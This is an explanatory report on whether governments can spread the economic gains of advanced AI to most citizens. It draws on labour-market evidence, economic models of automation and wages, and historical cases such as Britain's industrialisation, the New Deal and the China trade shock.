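# Can governments steer the transition to advanced AI so that most citizens benefit?

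## What would it mean for most citizens to benefit, and what must a government be able to do?

Advanced AI means AI systems that can do a large and growing share of economically valuable work, including systems that may arrive in the next few years. As these systems spread, the same number of people can produce more, so average income should rise. Whether most people end up better off also depends on who owns the systems, whether people lose jobs to them, and how governments tax and spend. The dispute is over whether national governments and legislatures can manage this shift so that the majority gains.

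Part of the disagreement is economic. Optimists expect cheaper goods and new kinds of work to spread the gains to most households without much help, while pessimists expect the owners of chips, models and data centres to keep them. Part is political. Rich countries already tax and redistribute on a large scale, so the tools exist, but many voters distrust the people who would use them, and the firms with the most at stake have money to spend on politics. People also disagree about what they owe one another. Two people who agree on every forecast about AI can still disagree on whether a comfortable life on a public payment counts as benefiting. Levi (2019), in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, uses the term "moral economy" for the rights and obligations outside the market that tie citizens, governments and companies together. Her main example is labour. By the mid-twentieth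 century, most industrial countries had built a framework of labour rights and citizen benefits that spread the gains from rising productivity. In recent decades, she writes, real wages in the United States have declined even as productivity grew.

### Income, security and say

"Most citizens benefit" here means that the median household, the one in the middle when households are ranked by income, has a higher income after taxes and transfers, is at no greater risk of losing a job, and keeps its say over public decisions. Transfers are payments such as pensions and unemployment benefit. Income has to be adjusted for prices, since AI may make some things much cheaper. It should be compared with what the household would have had without advanced AI, but nobody can observe that, so in practice people compare it with income in the years before.

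Average income is a bad guide to any of this. Take a country of five households, with yearly incomes in thousands of dollars:

| Household | Before AI | After AI, no new policy | After AI, with a tax and an equal payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 18 | 22.2 |
| B | 30 | 27 | 31.2 |
| C | 40 | 36 | 40.2 |
| D | 60 | 64 | 68.2 |
| E | 100 | 205 | 188.2 |
| Average | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| Median | 40 | 36 | 40.2 |

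Without new policy, the average rises by 40 per cent, the median falls by 10 per cent, and three of the five households are poorer. In the last column, the government takes a fifth of household E's gain ($21,000 of $105,000) and pays every household an equal $4,200. Every household is then better off than at the start, though household C gains only $200 a year. The example is simple because it leaves out the possibility that the tax shrinks output, that E moves its income abroad, or that the payments fail to arrive.

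The median can also mislead, because it describes whichever household is in the middle, which may not be the same household over time. Suppose instead that A rises from 20 to 45 while B, C, D and E fall to 28, 38, 58 and 95. The median rises from 40 to 45, even though four of the five households are worse off. This is one reason to look at security as well, meaning how likely a household is to lose its main job, how far its income would drop, and how long it would take to recover.

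Citizens' say over decisions is harder to measure and easy to leave out, but it affects how secure their income is. A household living on a payment that the next government can cancel is in a weaker position than one with the same income and some means of defending it. Votes are one such means, and organised labour has been another. Levi reports that union membership among US private-sector workers fell from over 35 per cent in 1954 to 6.4 per cent in her most recent figures.

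The labour share, which also comes up in nearly every argument about AI and income, is the fraction of national income that people receive for work. The rest, the capital share, goes to owners of assets. A shopkeeper's earnings mix pay for her hours with a return on her shop, so statisticians have to decide how to divide them. The International Labour Organization's estimates, available in Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026), include wages, benefits in kind, employers' social contributions and the part of self-employed income that rewards work. The US labour share was 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). AI cannot be the whole explanation, since the share has been falling for decades,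 and GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes.

A falling labour share also doesn't settle whether the median household is worse off. If the share drops from 60 to 50 per cent while output grows by 30 per cent, total pay still rises, from 60 to 65 per cent of the original output. Total pay also combines chief executives' salaries with cleaners', so it doesn't show how pay is distributed. The labour share is perhaps more useful as a warning to finance ministries, because wages are a large part of the tax base (what governments tax) in most rich countries.

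### Capacity and will

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides. Political scientists cut it up in different ways. Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan’s Latent Dimensions*, work with extractive, coercive and administrative capacity: raising revenue, compelling obedience and running the machinery of policy. Wang (2025), in *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making*, uses extractive, coercive, delivery and informational capacity. For spreading the gains from AI the four parts come down to this:

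- Information: knowing who has lost work, and which firms are earning what.
- Revenue: collecting the tax.
- Delivery: getting money, training or services to the right people in time.
- Enforcement: making firms and individuals follow the rules.

These parts depend on each other. A tax office has to reach people, keep records on them, employ honest collectors and catch evaders, so raising revenue requires all the other parts. Hanson and Sigman estimated state capacity for countries around the world from 1960 to 2015 and found strong links between the three dimensions they used. But a country can still have an excellent tax office and a poor employment service.

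The kind of capacity a government builds also matters. Wang compared the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore and concluded that governments invest more in extractive capacity the more sharply their leaders perceive foreign rivalry over AI. Wang uses the term to mean the ability to mobilise capital and data for a national AI industry. A state can have that ability and still have no quick way of getting money to a redundant call-centre worker.

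Capacity is hard to measure in advance. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose indicators of how well a society could withstand AI-related shocks, including tax revenue as a share of GDP and the impartiality of public services. They distinguish coping capacity, which helps in the immediate aftermath, from adaptive capacity, which changes conditions over the longer run. If AI displaced workers, coping capacity would include unemployment insurance that pays out quickly, while adaptive capacity would include the ability to rebuild a tax system that depends on wages. When Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia for cyber, chemical and biological risks, they could not tell whether the country's results were good enough because there was no agreed standard of adequate resilience.

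Capacity is different from political will. A government that sends nothing to displaced workers may have no register of who they are, or its ministers may have decided not to pay. The two cases look the same from outside but need different remedies. Hanson and Sigman therefore warn against judging capacity by a state's effects on society. They cite Francis Fukuyama's description of the United States as having a limited range of activities but great strength within that range. Centeno, Kohli and Yashar, in *Unpacking States in the Developing World*, put a separate step, "political deployment", between a bureaucracy's capacity and what the state achieves. Their examples are Nazi Germany, apartheid South Africa and Pinochet's Chile, which scholars have often described as highly capable states. Capacity is therefore necessary for majority benefit but far from sufficient.

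### Trust and capture

Public trust is citizens' expectation that government will act competently and in their interest. Citrin and Stoker describe trust as a relation in which A trusts B to do X. The X matters because a pensioner may trust the pension office to pay on time but expect nothing good from parliament's next AI bill. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, surveys trust regularly. Its *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) reports that about four in ten people place high or moderately high trust in their national government.

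Levi describes a trustworthy government as one that keeps its promises (or has exceptionally good reasons when it does not), decides and enforces fairly, and delivers goods and services. People can think a government more or less trustworthy than it is, and their judgement matters because it affects compliance. Levi argues that when citizens believe a government is trustworthy and will punish free-riders, they feel an obligation to obey, and they pay taxes they might otherwise have dodged. She calls this "quasi-voluntary" compliance because the law still requires it.

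Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, through its own efforts, shifts policy away from the public interest and towards its own. People use the term loosely, and in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) call for a much higher standard of proof. They argue that anyone alleging capture should give a refutable account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. An industry's profit from a rule is weak evidence of capture, since rules that serve the public can also be profitable.

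Carpenter and Moss use a letter from 1892 as a cautionary example. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the new federal railway commission, because the commission would in time come to share the railroads' view. The letter records only the prediction of one man with a stake in the outcome, though writers have quoted it ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Under weak capture, the public loses some of the benefit of regulation but is still better off than with none. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced entirely. The difference matters for AI policy because a finding of weak capture supports repairing a rule but not abolishing it.

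### From noticing a problem to keeping a policy

For any policy to succeed, the government must notice the problem, decide what to do, raise the money, deliver the help, enforce the rules and keep the policy in place. For example, the policy might be a monthly payment to people who lose work to AI, funded by a new tax on AI companies' profits.

Officials first have to notice that people are losing work and that AI is the reason. This depends mostly on the government's capacity, but special interests also matter because the firms that sell AI hold much of the data on how customers use it. The legislature then has to decide what to do. Political will matters most at this stage, and lobbyists have their best chance to influence the outcome. Low trust also hurts, because voters who doubt that the money will reach them have little reason to back a new tax. Foreign constraints already affect the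 debate through warnings that companies will leave. The OECD also lists tight budgets, slow internal processes and the difficulty of reaching agreement as obstacles.

Foreign constraints limit a government most when it raises the money, since a company may be able to book its profits in another country. Raising money also depends on the capacity of the tax office. Delivering benefits requires capacity too, as well as trust, because people who fear or despise an agency may never apply to it. During enforcement, officials have to catch both companies that hide profits and claimants who never lost a job. Capture can happen at this stage without any change in the law, if inspectors stop inspecting. The OECD notes that a government can rely less on enforcement when people trust it.

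Reformers tend to forget that the policy also has to be kept in place. A later legislature can repeal the tax or let inflation reduce the value of the payment. The companies that pay the tax have a lasting reason to push for this, and they can cite a neighbouring country's lower rate to support their case. A large group of people who receive the payment and trust that it will continue helps to counter that pressure.

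A policy can fail even when each step is likely to succeed. As a rough calculation, if each of the six steps has a 90 per cent chance of success and the chances are independent, all six will succeed about 53 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent per step, the figure is 26 per cent. In practice, the chances are not independent. Distrust can undermine several steps at once, so failures would probably cluster in the same countries.

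### The problem of speed

By late 2026 the leading AI systems write software, solve hard problems in mathematics and science, and work as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They are improving quickly. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, points out that recent gains came from better methods after a model's initial training and from more computation while it works, as well as from larger training runs. A rule tied only to the size of the training run would miss much of the change. Progress has also been uneven, with systems that excel in difficult fields and stumble on tasks that look simpler, so it is hard to predict which jobs will be affected next. Governments work on yearly budgets and on laws meant to last for years. Suppose, for illustration, that the length of task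 an AI system can finish doubles every six months. That length would grow eightfold over the course of a budget that takes eighteen months from first estimate to last payment, and about a thousandfold while a law stands unrevised for five years.

Legislators could respond by acting early, but if they move too soon, a weak or badly aimed measure may become entrenched. If they wait for good evidence, the harm may already be done. The safety report calls this an "evidence dilemma". Xavier recommends reviews on a fixed cycle and "if-then" triggers, where a legislature agrees in advance what will happen once some indicator crosses a line. Xavier has AI safeguards in mind and has not tested the scheme, but unemployment benefits could work the same way, with legislators deciding before a shock that benefits will rise automatically when job losses pass a threshold.

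A trigger can't respond until the statistic it depends on is published, though. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Sector* series (2026) included a third-quarter figure for the US labour share by November 5, about five weeks after the quarter ended. It showed a further fall, at an annual rate of 2.9 per cent. The international estimates come out far more slowly. Our World in Data updated them in July 2026 with figures through 2025, and expects the next update in July 2027.

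## Would the gains reach most people without government action?

Some of the gains would reach most households even if governments did nothing new, mainly through lower prices. When AI cuts the cost of a translation or a tax return, competing firms pass part of the saving on to customers. Many AI services also have free basic versions. A free AI tutor is worth most to families that could never have paid for a human one, but it doesn't help them pay for other expenses such as rent.

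Lower prices can protect jobs as well. The economist Raghuram Rajan, in Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*, describes the Jevons effect, in which lower prices raise sales and the extra sales create work. Whether this saves jobs depends on how much sales rise. Suppose an agency sells 100 translations a month, each taking ten hours of human work, and AI halves the hours. If sales rise to 180, the agency needs 900 hours of work instead of 1,000. It needs more staff only if sales more than double. Rajan also expects AI to help people start businesses by doing the bookkeeping and web programming that a sole trader can't afford to hire someone to do. AI can also make some workers more valuable, such as a nurse practitioner who can treat more illnesses with medical AI.

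Other forces concentrate the gains. Demand falls for workers whose tasks AI can do cheaply, and much of what employers save on wages goes to shareholders and AI suppliers. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, points out that AI systems are expensive to develop but cheap to copy, and that they improve with use, which favours the largest suppliers. Owners of scarce inputs such as computing power, energy and land can also charge more. Households with few shares and no land receive little of this money.

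### Higher output and lower wages

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model who gains and who loses. They divide workers into three groups by their relationship to AI. Substitutable workers, such as customer service staff and routine coders, do tasks that AI can also do. Complementary workers, such as machine learning engineers, can build AI or work elsewhere. A third group, including nurses and managers, uses AI without competing with it or building it. This group's pay rises in line with total output, so Jackson and Kanik leave these workers out of their analysis of transfers.

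In the model, AI can fully substitute for some workers, so employers won't pay them more than the price of AI that does the same work. As AI becomes more productive, its price falls and these workers' wages fall with it. Nobody becomes unemployed, but people move to other tasks and accept lower pay. AI companies compete with other employers for workers who complement AI, and those workers' pay rises faster than output.

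The table applies their equations to a simple case. The two groups are equal in size and equally important in producing goods, and only complementary workers build AI. Everyone earns $50,000 when AI first becomes worth using, which is the point where the table sets AI productivity to 1.

| AI productivity | Substitutable wage | Complementary wage | Average wage | Tax on complementary wages needed to restore the other group to $50,000 |
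|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | 0% |
| 2 | $35,400 | $70,700 | $53,000 | 20.7% |
| 4 | $25,000 | $100,000 | $62,500 | 25.0% |
| 9 | $16,700 | $150,000 | $83,300 | 22.2% |

At a productivity of 4, the average wage has risen by a quarter, but substitutable workers have lost half their pay. A 25 per cent tax on complementary workers would bring substitutable workers back to $50,000 and leave complementary workers with $75,000. A slightly higher rate would make both groups better off than at the start. The rate needed to restore substitutable workers' income eventually falls, because complementary workers' pay grows faster than the shortfall. Keeping the two groups' incomes equal would take a higher tax, 37.5 per cent at a productivity of 4 and 44.4 per cent at 9.

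Cheaper goods don't make up for substitutable workers' low pay in this model, because its wages already account for prices. Retraining raises the pay of those who retrain, but it doesn't change the ratio between engineers' wages and substitutable workers' wages. When more people become engineers, engineers' pay falls, which makes AI cheaper to build and lowers substitutable workers' pay in proportion.

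The fall in wages depends mainly on AI being a perfect substitute for some workers. If employers still want a person to check the AI's work or deal with an angry customer, wages depend less on the price of AI. Jackson and Kanik also leave out new kinds of work, which they acknowledge could absorb more people. The painless transfer depends on a different assumption, that people supply the same amount of labour whatever the tax. If engineers worked less or emigrated, there would be less to share. The specific equations matter less, because wages move in the same directions when Jackson and Kanik use a more general form.

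How long the losses last depends on whether workers whom AI can replace are able to move into building it. If they are, their wages eventually stop falling and rise again with output. If AI can replace them in that work too, the pay gap keeps widening. The second case is perhaps more realistic, since AI systems already write much software.

A single AI supplier would charge more than competing suppliers would, which would slow adoption. Wages would then fall less for workers AI can replace, but total output would be lower. Early on, the supplier's profits would also be too small to compensate the people who lose out.

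### The AI Layoff Trap

Jackson and Kanik assume that firms can sell everything they produce. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, however, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) conclude that when the people who lose their jobs are also the customers, each firm automates more than firms would choose if they decided together.

Suppose an industry has seven identical firms, and a worker is paid $100 for a task that AI can do for $30. A firm saves $70 by automating the task. The worker recovers 30 per cent of the lost income from a new job or benefits and is $70 poorer. If workers spend half their income on the industry's products, the industry loses $35 in sales. The firm that automated bears only a seventh of that loss, so it weighs a $70 saving against a $5 loss, while its rivals lose the other $30.

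What stops the firm from automating everything is that each further task is harder to hand over to AI. Write *s* for the saving per task, *ℓ* for the industry's lost sales, *N* for the number of firms and *k* for how steeply the cost of integrating AI rises. The share of tasks automated is then:

- (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) / *k* when each firm decides alone
- (*s* − *ℓ*) / *k* when the firms maximise their joint profit

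With *k* at $100, each firm automates 65 per cent of tasks, although 35 per cent would maximise their joint profit. Automation raises profit by about $1.60 per original job at 65 per cent, against $6.10 at 35 per cent. Workers' total income falls by 45.5 per cent at the higher rate and 24.5 per cent at the lower one, so workers lose even at the rate that is best for firms. Firms would still choose 65 per cent if they foresaw this result, because each firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do. A promise to automate less would collapse, since every firm would gain by breaking it.

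Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter:

| Case | Each firm alone | Firms jointly | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Two firms instead of seven | 52.5% | 35% | 17.5 |
| Owners spend half their profits in the industry instead of none | 61.3% | 35% | 26.3 |
| Displaced workers recover 90% of lost income instead of 30% | 69.3% | 65% | 4.3 |
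| Workers spend 5% of their income in the industry instead of 50% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 3 |

The result depends heavily on how much income displaced workers recover. At full recovery the gap disappears, and if workers move to better-paid jobs, firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that workers laid off in the past suffered large and lasting losses of earnings, so a 90 per cent recovery looks optimistic. Falling wages reduce the saving from automation, but they don't solve the problem, because firms that automate still ignore most of the harm to their rivals' sales.

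The assumption about spending is weaker, because no ordinary industry gets half of its workers' income back in sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all the others, so a model of one industry understates the harm. That reply is fair only if many industries automate at once. The model also has no central bank to cut interest rates when spending drops. It measures the loss in money, although in the basic version firms produce the same quantity of goods throughout and sell them at lower prices. They accept that, when AI also raises output, their measure understates what people can actually buy. The model's case that incentives conflict is convincing, but the size of the loss is much less certain.

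The two models also differ on the effects of competition. In Jackson and Kanik's model, competition among AI suppliers increases the total available to share, while in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's, competition among the firms that use AI makes excessive automation worse, and only a tax on automated tasks fully corrects it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement has not yet reached the scale their theory requires. The sign to look for would be falling profits alongside mass layoffs.

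### Jobs, pay and productivity so far

The clearest evidence of harm concerns young Americans. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used monthly records from the payroll company ADP to track employment by age and occupation. They compared occupations where AI can do many of the tasks, such as software engineering and customer service, with less exposed ones. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, covers millions of workers up to June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed ones. A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. The update found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of job losses across the whole economy.

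Most of the gap came from employers hiring fewer young people, and base pay changed little. Employment fell in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, but was flat or rising where they use it more as an aid. Young workers also did worse in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on knowledge learned through practice.

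Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have proved that AI caused the gap. It remains when they exclude technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they account for education. Some of the divergence also began before AI use was widespread, and the gaps are larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

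Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same problem in US household survey data and did not find it. They compared the change in recent graduates' unemployment in June to August 2026 with the change among older graduates and among young people without degrees. This difference-in-differences design removes anything that affects all the groups equally. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly relative to either group. Counting people who wanted a job but were not classed as unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

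Both findings could be right. A graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a job in a shop adds to the gap in the payroll study but isn't unemployed, though they may be much worse off. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, likewise suggest that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment. Meanwhile, Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, saw mounting evidence in September that the wider job market's recovery had regained some momentum.

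*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) uses records of how people use Anthropic's Claude to classify 321 occupations by exposure to AI, and compares their pay and employment from 2015 to 2025. After 2023, real wage growth in the high-exposure occupations was 6.7 per cent lower, with no detectable effect on employment. The decline was 10.7 per cent for the lowest-paid quarter and insignificant for top earners. Edlich and Slok estimate the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. Jackson and Kanik's model predicts this combination of falling pay and steady employment, but it is the reverse of the payroll finding. Edlich and Slok work for Apollo, an investment firm, and something else may have held back low earners' pay after 2023, so this result needs confirmation from other data.

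National productivity figures may take longer to show an effect. In Jackson and Kanik's model, an improvement in AI raises total output in proportion to AI's share of spending. If that share were 2 per cent, a 10 per cent improvement would add only 0.2 per cent to output, though the effect grows as the share does. The latest fall in the US labour share is bad for wage earners, whether or not AI caused it. It means that the value of output per hour was growing nearly three percentage points a year faster than hourly pay in the third quarter of 2026.

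### How fast displacement could come

The pace of job losses matters because people need time to find other work. If 1 per cent of workers lose their jobs to AI each year and take six months to find comparable ones, about 0.5 per cent of the workforce is looking at any moment. If 5 per cent lose their jobs each year and the search takes two years, the figure is 10 per cent. Even an economy that eventually replaces every lost job can go through a long bad period, similar to the slow wage growth in early industrial Britain.

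In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that how fast this happens will depend on how fast people and organisations change. AI may find promising drugs faster, for instance, but patients still have to wait for clinical trials. They also see a growing gap between AI's results on tasks whose answers are easy to check and on open-ended ones. An earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal without escaping human control. Adoption figures give this view some support. Rajan cites a US Census Bureau survey from May 2026 in which 20 per cent of firms with fewer than 20 employees used AI in any business function, compared with 37 per cent of those with at least 250.

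Some investors go further. Fortune (2026) reported that David George of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz called an AI "job apocalypse" a "complete fantasy". His firm profits from the spread of AI. It argues that economies have always produced new jobs, but that history gives little indication of how long new jobs will take to appear.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. In the payroll data, the gap for young workers in exposed occupations has been widening by about four percentage points a year, well short of the eight or so needed to reach 50 per cent by May 2030. This comparison is rough, because the gap is not the same measure as the share of jobs eliminated, and it may not widen at a steady rate when the technology is improving this quickly. In February 2026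 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. His explanation is weak evidence of what AI can replace, because executives have reasons to blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway.

Even if companies adopt AI slowly at first, workers could still lose their jobs quickly later. Many large companies are still running trials and putting off decisions about hiring and firing until the costs are clearer, according to Chicago Booth Review. Rajan expects competition to force them to adopt AI more fully. If the costs become clear to many of them at about the same time, they could make years of postponed job cuts at once.

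## Have governments managed earlier economic upheavals for the benefit of the majority?

Governments have sometimes spread the gains from an economic upheaval widely, but they usually acted late, and the people who lost first rarely got much. Britain's industrialisation is the case people cite most in arguments about AI. The United States between the 1880s and the 1930s is a better example of a government building new institutions. Economists can measure how much government help achieved during the surge of Chinese imports into the United States after 2000, because they have records of individual workers.

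### Britain's slow gains

In the 1840s, Friedrich Engels accused English industrialists of getting rich at their workers' expense. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) estimates that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. During the pause, when wages lagged behind output, labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent to about 50 per cent, and the share going to profits rose from 20 per cent to more than 40 per cent.

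In Allen's explanation, new technology raised the demand for capital and the rate of profit doubled. Owners saved and reinvested much of these profits. By the middle of the century Britain had enough capital to make full use of the technology, and from then on wages rose roughly in line with output. If Allen is right, investment ended the pause in wage growth, and Parliament deserves little of the credit.

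In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) disputes much of this. He recalculates Allen's output figure as 39 per cent and gets nearly the same result from newer data. He also cites higher wage growth estimates from Gregory Clark and from Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, but sees no good reason to prefer their data.

| Estimates for 1780–1840 | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
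|---|---|---|
| Allen | 46% | 12% |
| Crafts, with newer output data and a price index by Allen | 38% | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | – | 35% |
| Clark | – | 46.5% |

Crafts's larger objection is that economists should measure labour's share by comparing wages with the prices of what the economy produces. Comparing wages with the prices of what workers buy measures living standards instead. These two sets of prices diverged in Britain because manufactured goods such as cotton cloth became much cheaper. If yarn gets cheaper while a spinner's wage stays the same, she may take a bigger share of the mill's income, but she can't buy any more bread. Using output prices, Crafts finds that labour's share rose slightly, from 55.8 per cent in 1800 to 60.2 per cent in 1860. Profits grew at the expense of landlords' rents.

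Crafts has the better output data, so the collapse in labour's share now looks doubtful. The slow rise in living standards is harder to dismiss. Even Clark's estimate is only about 0.6 per cent a year, and Allen's is 0.2 per cent. Crafts considers this a fairly good outcome, because such fast population growth would have lowered wages in earlier centuries. Handloom weavers, who had to compete with power looms, did much worse than these averages.

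Parliament's first response favoured employers. It banned unions in 1799 and 1800, made breaking machines punishable by death in 1812, and restricted grain imports in 1815 through the Corn Laws, which kept food prices high until their repeal in 1846. Poor relief helped some people, mainly by paying men to stay in the countryside. Parliament legalised unions in 1824 but did not give them secure legal status until 1871. In 1833 it barred children under nine from most textile mills and appointed four inspectors to enforce the rule across the country. In 1847, more than 70 years after spinning was mechanised, it limited women and teenagers in those mills to ten hours a day.

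### Why Parliament widened the vote

Few factory workers could vote when Parliament passed these laws. It extended the vote mainly to middle-class men in 1832, to many urban working men in 1867, and to many rural ones in 1884. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that the elite gave up power because it feared revolution. Protesters can frighten a government into promising them money, but the promise doesn't satisfy them because they know the government can break it once they go home. Giving them the vote is more convincing because they can use it to defend their gains after the protests end.

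The timing partly supports this account. Riots preceded the reform of 1832, and a large demonstration in London turned violent the year before the reform of 1867. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that the rural riots of 1830 and 1831 led nearby voters to elect more supporters of reform. But the Chartists, who organised mass petitions between 1838 and 1848, got nothing from Parliament. A government that can suppress a revolt has less reason to give in, and by 1848 the British government had police, railways and the telegraph to help it do so.

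Other explanations for the wider franchise depend less on fear of revolt. In 1867 Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives accepted a wider franchise than the Liberals had proposed a year earlier, partly to keep control of reform and win over new voters. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that part of the elite itself wanted a larger electorate, because politicians who could win a small one by handing out favours would then have to offer public goods such as clean water and drains, which the growing cities badly needed. Fear of revolt probably best explains the 1832 reform, and party competition explains more of those in 1867 and 1884.

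On Allen's figures, wages began to rise decades before most working men could vote, so extending the vote to them can't have started the recovery. It probably mattered more for later measures, including state schooling from 1870, old-age pensions in 1908, and sickness and unemployment insurance in 1911.

### The United States builds new institutions

American industrialisation also produced losers, including farmers who depended on a single railway and workers injured in factories. Reformers responded by creating state regulatory agencies and public utilities, as Rahman (2024) recounts in *Building the Government We Need*. Congress set up a federal railway commission in 1887 and gained the power to tax incomes freely through a constitutional amendment in 1913.

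The larger change came after the economy collapsed. By 1933 about a quarter of American workers had no job. President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal created a large federal bureaucracy to regulate markets and workplaces and pay benefits. In 1935 Congress passed a law protecting the right to form unions, as well as the Social Security Act, which established old-age pensions and unemployment insurance.

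The federal government had no list of the country's workers, so it handed out forms through post offices, and by mid-1937 more than 30 million people had Social Security numbers. Employers began to deduct contributions that year, but regular monthly pensions did not begin until 1940. Congress had excluded farm and domestic workers, and with them a large share of Black workers. Unemployment stayed high until the United States began producing for the Second World War. The New Deal was therefore slow to help people who had lost their jobs in 1930, although it gave later generations much more security.

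The previous government had been voted out in 1932, strikes spread in 1934, and the retired doctor Francis Townsend led a mass movement for generous old-age pensions. Rahman suggests that states gain capacity partly in response to such public pressure. Politicians in the 1930s were probably more worried about losing elections than about revolution.

The Depression also weakened opposition to reform by ruining many business owners and discrediting others. An AI boom could strengthen that opposition, because the firms with the most to lose from new taxes would be getting richer.

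### The China shock

China's exports of manufactured goods soared after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. US manufacturing employment fell from 17.2 million in 1999 to 11.4 million in 2011, according to *Import Competition and the Great U.S. Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, NBER, 2014). The paper estimates that Chinese imports caused a net loss of 2.0 to 2.4 million US jobs over those years, allowing for knock-on effects elsewhere in the economy.

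Most economists had expected displaced factory workers to find other jobs or move away. Autor, Dorn and Hanson tested this in *The China Syndrome* (2013) by comparing US local labour markets that specialised in industries facing heavy Chinese competition with those that did not. They used Chinese exports to other rich countries to isolate China's contribution, since US imports can also rise for domestic reasons such as strong consumer demand. Between 1990 and 2007, exposed areas had higher unemployment, lower wages and fewer people in the labour force. Import competition explained about a quarter of the national fall in manufacturing employment.

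Chinese competition stopped intensifying around 2010, but *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that exposed areas still had lower employment rates and incomes in 2019. About 86 per cent of the loss in manufacturing employment showed up as a lower overall employment rate. Among people born in the United States, only those aged 25 to 39 moved away in noticeable numbers. Government transfers replaced little of the lost income, and most of the increase in transfers came through Social Security and Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people.

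This method shows how much worse exposed areas did than others, but it can't show by itself whether the country as a whole lost. Most trade models suggest that the country gained slightly. After allowing for cheaper goods, 6.3 per cent of Americans suffered net losses in real income, according to Stanford SCCEI's *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects*. The calculation compares average incomes by area, so it misses people who lost their jobs in places that gained overall. Even so, the median household probably gained slightly. Judged by income alone, the China shock would count as a case where most citizens benefited, though a minority suffered large losses.

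*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) followed people as well as places by linking employment records to census data for 2000 to 2019. After 2010, exposed areas gained more than enough jobs outside manufacturing to replace those they had lost. Yet the employment rate in these areas fell further than elsewhere, because fewer people left and new workers arrived. For example, if a town with 1,000 adults and 600 jobs grows to 1,100 adults and 610 jobs, its employment rate drops from 60 to about 55 per cent even though it has more jobs.

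The new jobs went largely to young adults and immigrants entering work for the first time, and many were in low-paying services such as shops and restaurants. Former factory workers mostly stayed where they were and, on average, did not recover their earnings. A government tracking only the number of jobs in each town would have concluded that the problem was over.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance

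In 1962 the US Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered extended unemployment payments and free retraining to workers who could show that they had lost their jobs to imports. *Costs and Benefits of Trade Adjustment Assistance* (Aho and Bayard, 1984) describes the package that included the programme as a way to secure labour's support for trade talks.

US Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers displaced by trade, had an erratic history. Leibenluft (2026) recounts in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* that officials approved none of the 26 applications in the first six years. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and officials approved nearly 700,000 workers in 1980. Under President Reagan the approval rate fell from 81 per cent to below 15 per cent. Congress expanded the programme again in 2009, then let it lapse in 2022.

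The programme helped few of the workers it was meant for. It covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training, although Chinese competition eliminated as many as 2 million jobs in the early to mid-2000s. Workers or their representatives had to petition the Department of Labor, whose investigators then had to separate the effect of imports from that of new machinery or bad management. Leibenluft thinks fear of helping the "wrong" people did much to limit the programme. Uncertain funding also made it hard for states to hire permanent staff.

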